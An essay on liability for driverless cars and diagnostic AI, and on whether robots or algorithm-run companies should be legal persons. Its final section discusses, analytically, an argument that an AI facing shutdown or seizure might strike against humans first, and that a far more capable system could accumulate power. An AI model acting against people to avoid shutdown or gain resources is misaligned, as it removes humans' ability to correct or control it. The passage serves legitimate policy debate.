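Under negligence, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road at night and a driver fails to stop in time. If a reasonable driver would also have hit the child, she is not liable. But if the court instead compares her with a driverless car, she is liable whenever the car would have stopped. Under that standard, more ordinary driving becomes negligent as the machines improve.

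In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, recommends holding people to the machine's standard once machines are safer than people and it is practical to use them instead. He would not ban human driving, out of respect for people's freedom, but drivers would eventually have to pay for nearly all the harm they caused.

He has a strong economic argument. Suppose a human driver causes €500 of expected harm a year but is liable only for the €250 that comes from carelessness by today's standards. A driverless car causes €300, and its maker is strictly liable for all of it. The human then pays €250 for insurance while the safer car carries a charge of €300, so the law makes the more dangerous option cheaper.

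Abbott would correct this by changing liability for both machines and humans. While humans are still the benchmark, a supplier that shows its machine is safer than a reasonable person would be liable only when the machine does something that would be negligent in a human. Later, courts would hold humans to the machine's standard. If a driver's accidents cost €500 and a driverless car would have avoided €400 of that, her insurance would rise to €400, giving her a reason to switch.

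Eidenmüller accepts that a welfarist should favour a common standard, and for him this is a reason to reject pure welfarism. In the Oxford Faculty of Law post, he objects that it treats humans and machines as if they were the same. He also fears that it would shut people out of activities central to their lives, such as driving a car or going for a walk.

The first objection doesn't quite apply to Abbott. The central thesis of his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) is that the law should not discriminate between human and AI behaviour, but he denies that machines deserve rights and defends the principle only because it benefits people. His rule also wouldn't affect walking, since nobody can send a machine for a walk in their place.

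The fear about driving also seems exaggerated. In the example, the new standard costs the driver €150 a year, which is unlikely to stop her from driving. Germany already makes the keeper of a car liable for most injuries it causes, even if no one was careless, and Germans still drive a great deal.

Eidenmüller's argument is stronger when he asks what counts as a wrong. A court that finds a driver negligent is telling her that she should have done better, which seems unfair if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott accepts that a person's best efforts would eventually not be enough to avoid liability, but argues that this fits the reasoning behind the reasonable person standard. He borrows the phrase "hasty and awkward" from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who used it for the clumsy man whom the law holds to the same standard as everyone else. But most people can meet the reasonable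 person's standard most of the time, and no human driver could meet the machine's. Abbott could say that the driver should have let the machine drive. That criticism is fair if she owns a driverless car and switched the system off, but not if she cannot afford one.

Strict liability for human drivers would avoid most of this dispute. The driver would pay the full €500 and the carmaker the full €300, so prices would reflect the difference in danger. No court would have to call the driver careless for having human reflexes.

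### Doctors

Medicine is a harder case for Eidenmüller than driving. A motorist's pleasure in driving matters, but few people would let a doctor who misses tumours keep reading scans just because she enjoys it. He acknowledges that new technology already raises the standard of care for doctors. Treatment becomes safer and more expensive, so fewer doctors treat fewer patients but treat them better. He accepts this as long as the effect on human activity is limited, but objects when the law demands superhuman ability.

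Abbott goes much further. He argues that it will be unethical to let doctors compete with AI that is vastly safer than they are.

Suppose a radiologist finds the tumour in 850 of 1,000 patients who have one, and a program finds it in 950. Under the Bolam test, which English courts use, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. So a radiologist who misses a faint tumour that many of her colleagues would also have missed is not liable. Under Abbott's standard, she is liable if the program would have found it.

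A court could instead ask whether she should have used the program. Abbott cites an American case, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), that supports this approach. Eye specialists had not given a young patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, because their profession did not routinely test people of her age. The Washington Supreme Court held them liable anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless. If a reliable program costs a few euros per scan, a hospital that doesn't use it is careless in a way humans can easily avoid.

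Abbott thinks his standard works better than asking what a reasonable person with a machine would have done. For medicine, the duty to use the machine seems preferable. It provides most of the benefit without requiring superhuman eyesight from anyone, and it lets the doctor notice when the program is wrong. If doctors who overrule the program do more harm than good, the second advantage disappears and Abbott's case becomes much stronger.

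### When is an algorithm defective?

Courts need a benchmark for the machine as well, at least where the victim has to prove a defect. They could compare the machine with a competent human driver, with the best available algorithm, or with human drivers' overall record.

Suppose a child runs out 25 metres in front of a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h. The car takes one second to react and then brakes hard. It needs about 28 metres to stop, so it hits the child at roughly 22 km/h. A competent human who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 35 metres and hit the child at a much higher speed. A rival company's car reacts in half a second and would stop after 21 metres, before reaching the child.

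| Benchmark | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Competent human driver | A human would also have hit the child | No defect |
| Best available algorithm | The rival car would have stopped | Defect |
| Whole fleet's record | The fleet injures far fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do | No defect |

If the same fleet had a worse record than human drivers, the third verdict would change, although nothing about this accident would be different.

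The human benchmark is easy for a court to understand, but it lets a carmaker ignore a cheap improvement once its car drives slightly better than a human. It also fits badly with Eidenmüller's view that the law may hold machines to a higher standard than people. In *Law by Algorithm*, Eidenmüller and Wagner list an "optimal algorithm test" as one possible approach. Applied strictly, such a test would make every other carmaker liable for accidents that the best car would have avoided. Even the maker of the best car overall could be liable, since another company's car may handle black ice better. The new European product liability directive rules out this strict version by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market.

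A fleet's safety record helps a regulator decide whether to allow the cars on the road, but using it to decide liability can be unfair to an individual victim. If a driverless car enters a closed freeway lane and kills a road worker, the thousands of crashes the fleet avoided elsewhere are no reason to reject his family's claim. A competent human driver would have seen the barriers, so the human benchmark gives the better result in this case.

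A court can avoid the worst results by asking whether a feasible change to the software would have prevented the accident without causing more harm elsewhere. Experts would have to test this by running the old and revised software through the same large set of traffic situations. Usually only the carmaker has the necessary data and simulator, so a victim's claim may depend on whether the court can make the company hand them over.

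## Should a robot be a legal person?

The car itself is the last of the five possible answers to who should pay for a driverless car's accident. A car can pay only if the law lets it own money. Eidenmüller reasons that if it can own and owe money, we might conclude that it should also be able to acquire other property and make contracts. It would then be a legal person, as companies already are. He opposes this, but first explains why a utilitarian society might favour it.

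### The utilitarian case

Carmakers cannot fully foresee what a car that learns will do, so Eidenmüller suggests that the law might at some point have to excuse the manufacturer and hold the car liable instead. Smart cars also seem to act with a purpose, much as a person would in the same situation. People tend to treat humanlike robots as if they were human, so giving robots rights might discourage people from mistreating each other.

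The law already treats companies as persons, though nineteenth-century German jurists disagreed about why. Friedrich Carl von Savigny regarded a company's personality as a fiction, while Otto von Gierke thought a group could be a real person in its own right. Eidenmüller notes that, on either view, a robot seems no less real than a company.

Personhood might also allow new sanctions. A court could revoke the car's legal capacity, detain it for a while or order its destruction. Eidenmüller gives a Swiss example from 2015, when a robot in an art installation bought ecstasy and a fake Hungarian passport on the dark web. The St. Gallen police arrested the robot instead of the artist and released it after three months.

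Most of the concerns behind these arguments can be addressed without making robots legal persons. Under strict liability, a carmaker can be held liable even for conduct it couldn't foresee. Many countries punish cruelty to dogs without letting dogs own property. Police can already impound a car, and the loss falls on its owner. The threat of destruction deters a machine only if its software takes the threat into account, and scrapping one car achieves little if thousands of others run the same program.

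Companies are a better precedent, because they show that lawmakers can create persons simply for convenience. But a utilitarian would still have to show that robot persons would do more good than harm.

### Do machines understand rules?

Eidenmüller argues on epistemological grounds that legal capacity belongs to humans because only humans understand what rights and obligations mean. He says robots can conform to rules but cannot follow them. A driverless car may stop at every red light, but on this view it doesn't grasp that it has a duty to stop.

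Eidenmüller relies on two American philosophers. John Searle argued in 1980 that handling symbols correctly is not the same as understanding them. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back the ones listed there as the reply. His answers may be perfect, yet he understands none of them. According to Searle, a computer running a program is in the same position. Some critics replied that a robot with cameras would connect its symbols to real things. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more symbols.

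Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection, that human intelligence depends on practical know-how and common sense that nobody can write down as rules. For example, when a ball rolls into the road near a playground, an experienced driver slows down in case a child chases it, without consulting an explicit rule.

Even if both philosophers are right about machines, the law does not require understanding from everyone who holds rights. A newborn in Germany can own a house. German law does tie some legal powers to understanding, so a child under seven cannot make a binding contract and is generally not liable for damage.

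Eidenmüller could reply that babies grow up, but that doesn't cover adults who will never understand a contract. They are still legal persons, with guardians who act for them. If they are legal persons because they are human, then legal personhood doesn't depend on understanding. And if a guardian's understanding is enough, a robot with a guardian could be a legal person too.

Even the Kantian tradition leaves some room for robot personhood. Gruber, in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, starts from Kant's definition of a person as a subject to whom we can impute actions. Kant meant accountable human beings, but Gruber points out that the definition already shifts attention from a person's inner qualities to how others attribute actions to them. Lawyers can attribute actions to a company, and perhaps to a machine.

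Eidenmüller also admits in a footnote that his claim depends on a particular theory of rule-following. He rejects Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, in which someone follows a rule insofar as they behave as their community does. By that test, a car that drives as competent drivers do could count as following the rules of the road. He says his own conception is richer but doesn't argue for it.

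### Learning machines and mathematical proofs

Dreyfus's point about rules is strongest against the AI of his early career, when programmers tried to write down what experts knew. A modern driving system learns from examples, so nobody needs to write a rule about balls and playgrounds. Eidenmüller stresses that smart robots learn and are therefore unpredictable, so it is odd that he relies on the limits of explicit rules.

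Dreyfus considered learning systems in the 1992 edition that Eidenmüller cites, and doubted that they would generalise as humans do unless they shared our needs, our emotions and something like our bodies. This objection applies to today's machines, but it is a prediction about how well they will perform, so evidence can count against it.

Some of that evidence now comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems found proofs for famous problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve.

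If thinking means finding proofs like these, machines can think, and Eidenmüller's flat statement that they cannot is wrong. The proofs also count against a broad version of Dreyfus's view. Checking a proof means applying rules, but finding one requires a sense of which of countless possible steps are worth trying.

They don't refute Searle, because his argument already assumes that the machine performs perfectly. He could say that the systems produced correct strings of symbols without knowing what any of them meant. They also don't show that a machine understands what it means to make a promise. Under German law, a six-year-old could not sign a lease even after proving a famous theorem.

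Searle's view has therefore not been refuted, but a court can hardly use it, because if no performance could show that a machine understands, no judge could test for understanding. Judges cannot directly observe a human defendant's mind either, so they infer what she understood from what she said and did. Eidenmüller wrote that robots would never take part in hermeneutics, the art of interpretation. Language models now interpret contracts for paying clients, and to maintain his claim he would have to say that this only looks like interpretation.

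### Would robot persons dehumanise people?

Eidenmüller's ontological argument is that law expresses what we believe it means to be human. His examples are fundamental rights, such as free speech, and the disputes over abortion and same-sex marriage. He argues that letting machines be legal persons, own property and make contracts would "simply and literally" dehumanise the world, whatever the machines could do and even if they were smarter than us.

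Eidenmüller's examples show that people care about what the law expresses, but not that a robot with a bank account would make anyone less human. Companies have owned property and made contracts for centuries, and the rules that allow this express very little about humanity. He doesn't explain how he gets from the importance of human rights to the danger of robot property, so his conclusion is closer to an assertion than an argument.

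A narrower version of this argument would be more convincing. If robots had a right to free speech or a vote, their interests could compete directly with those of humans, and a firm that built a million robots could outvote a city. Even without such conflicts, people might value their own status less if they shared it with a product. The strength of these concerns depends on which rights robots would have. They are a good reason to deny robots the vote, but a weak reason to stop a self-driving taxi from paying for its own electricity.

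### Companies without people

Eidenmüller would deny robots powers that companies already have. His reason is that companies always act through humans, who sit on their boards and take the final decisions. In a blog post for the University of Oxford, he adds that this is true "at least for the time being".

Two years later, he and John Armour, a professor of law and finance at Oxford, showed that this period might end soon. Armour and Eidenmüller (2019), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, consider companies that algorithms run without human directors. They expect such companies to appear first as subsidiaries with one narrow task. A taxi firm could put each driverless car into its own company, and software would take the orders, send out the car and collect the fares.

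Some company laws already allow a company to have no human directors. The Cayman Islands don't require any director to be human. Delaware requires board members to be human, but on one reading of its law a company's charter can eliminate the board. Armour and Eidenmüller expect that if algorithms manage better than people, competition will push firms to replace their directors with algorithms.

They worry mainly about the people such a company might harm. A taxi company that owns little more than one car cannot compensate a badly injured pedestrian. Its shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and it has no human directors to sue. An algorithm also pursues its goal rigidly, and they ask whether we would want one to run a nuclear power plant with the main aim of raising the share price in the short term.

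They propose several safeguards:

- **Control of goals in advance.** The law would define a range of permissible objectives. The founders would have to declare that the controlling algorithm stays within it, and a company that strayed outside would lose its registration.
- **Strict liability.** The company would pay for harm from the algorithm's unlawful acts, without the defence that nobody could have discovered the flaw at the time.
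- **Compulsory insurance.** The company could not register without proof of a minimum amount of cover, which might depend on its line of business.

The control of goals is the weakest of these. A declaration that an algorithm pursues a lawful goal is weak evidence of how it will behave, and Armour and Eidenmüller accept that even a well-designed algorithm may act unlawfully. They also reject giving officials discretion to admit only socially acceptable companies, because the uncertainty would deter useful investment. Regulation would therefore depend mainly on liability and insurance.

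As an alternative to insurance, Armour and Eidenmüller consider unlimited liability for shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Suppose a taxi company has €50,000 and causes €1,000,000 of harm. A shareholder with 10% of the shares would owe 10% of the €950,000 shortfall, or €95,000, however little they had invested. This gives shareholders a strong reason to care about safety, but owners can use chains of foreign companies to avoid paying. Insurance avoids that problem, but a company could still register in whichever country requires the least insurance, and Armour and Eidenmüller expect a race to the bottom, at least in the short run.

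The 2019 paper badly weakens the 2017 reply. If companies differ from robots because humans make a company's final decisions, then a company without human directors is like a robot in this respect. Yet Armour and Eidenmüller would let such a company register and keep its legal personality, subject to safeguards, and they call the traditional case for requiring human directors weak.

Eidenmüller could still say that a company exists for the benefit of its human owners, whoever runs it. This distinction is better than the original one, and it fits CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (2021), which treats both companies and AI systems as tools through which humans act together. But it doesn't rule out robot persons that serve human owners in the same way.

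It may not even hold for every company. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends his earlier finding that American company statutes can already let software own property and make contracts. In the arrangement he describes, a founder sets up a limited liability company, binds it by agreement to do whatever the software decides, and then leaves, so that the company has no human members. Bayern answers critics who expect courts to find a way to stop this.

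### Who loses when the robot pays?

In *Robot Liability* (2018), a post on Oxford Law Blogs, Wagner, Eidenmüller's co-author on *Law by Algorithm*, treats legal personality as a tool that lawmakers should judge by its effects. He thinks debates about whether machines are intelligent or moral are irrelevant. He fears that a robot person would shield its maker and user from liability, as a company shields its shareholders.

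Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot with €50,000 in its own account, and the robot causes €1,000,000 of harm. If the robot alone is liable, the victims receive €50,000 and bear the other €950,000.

The manufacturer also has less reason to prevent the accident. If the chance of such an accident over the robot's life is 1% and a €3,000 sensor would halve it, the sensor reduces expected harm by €5,000 and is worth buying. But the manufacturer has only €50,000 at stake, so its expected saving is just €250. The table shows how compulsory insurance changes this if the manufacturer pays a premium that reflects the risk.

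| Who is liable | Victims receive | Victims bear | Manufacturer's saving from the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, without limit | €1,000,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Robot alone | €50,000 | €950,000 | €250 |
| Robot with €500,000 of insurance | €550,000 | €450,000 | €2,750 |
| Robot with €1,000,000 of insurance | €1,000,000 | €0 | €5,000 |

With €500,000 of cover, the victims are much better off, but the manufacturer still doesn't buy the sensor. With €1,000,000 it does, but the manufacturer's own liability and insurance would achieve as much without making the robot a legal person. Wagner argues that lawmakers who want to limit what manufacturers pay should debate a cap openly instead of hiding it in the idea of an electronic person.

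He allows one exception, for robots that users build themselves from separately sold hardware and software, because a victim might not know which firm to sue. If the robot had its own insurance, the victim would have one place to claim, and the insurer could then pursue whoever was responsible. But Britain's rule that a driverless car's insurer pays first provides the same benefit without making the car a person.

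Wagner's argument also weakens Eidenmüller's thesis that a utilitarian society should give smart robots legal personality. Wagner considers only costs and incentives, as a welfarist would, and still rejects personhood for now, so a society could reject it without relying on Kantian ideas about human dignity.

### Europe's electronic persons

Wagner was responding to a proposal from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. This status would make the robots responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and related fields objected in an open letter in 2018.

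The Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020, the Parliament changed its position and stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The new product liability directive does not provide for robots as defendants.

### American bans

Several American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, the word "person" in Tennessee's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software or any type of machine.

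Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to do the same. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, as Tony Rost notes in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but the bill stalled in the state Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In June, bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, was challenging Utah's law in court.

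The sponsors' reasons resemble those of both Eidenmüller and Wagner. An Idaho legislator did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences". *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, links this remark to the belief that other legal persons would dilute the rights of humans. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appeals to the religious doctrine that only humans bear God's image. In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he also says he wants courts to find the human who did wrong, not "some machine that somebody hid behind".

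A ban on robot persons does not by itself prevent people from using machines to avoid liability. Tennessee's definition excludes the software but not a company that the software runs. The Ohio bill deals with this more directly. It would also stop AI systems from leading a business, owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

It would also declare AI systems nonsentient, which is unnecessary. A legislature cannot settle by vote whether a machine has experiences, though it can decide who may own property. The post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* criticises this part of the bills most strongly and also advises lawmakers to avoid lasting decisions on personhood. Rost suggests that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. This would keep today's protection against liability shields and allow a new decision if the machines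 or the science change.

### Limited personhood

The scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have recently argued for a limited form of legal personhood for AI as a way to protect humans. They propose that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. If humans can switch off such a system or take everything it has, it may gain most by acting against them first. If it can make enforceable contracts, both sides can profit from continuing to trade, and the system would lose that future income by attacking its partners.

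This argument avoids the dispute about consciousness and gives a utilitarian a much better reason for personhood than the ones Eidenmüller lists. But trade keeps the peace only while the AI system gains more by trading with humans than it could by taking from them. A system that became far more capable than humans might no longer need them. By then, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* warns, personhood could have helped AI systems accumulate resources and power legally.

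Giving robots limited rights also risks leading to broader ones. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, opposes AI personhood but expects pressure for it, because American law develops by analogy and companies already have rights. Company personality began largely as a commercial convenience, and American companies now have constitutional rights to free speech. If lawmakers gave an AI system only the power to own property and make contracts, courts might later give it more rights.

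The safety argument doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, which has no ambitions that a contract could satisfy. The operator's company can collect fares and pay for repairs, and people injured by the taxi are better off with a claim against a solvent manufacturer or insurer than against the taxi itself.
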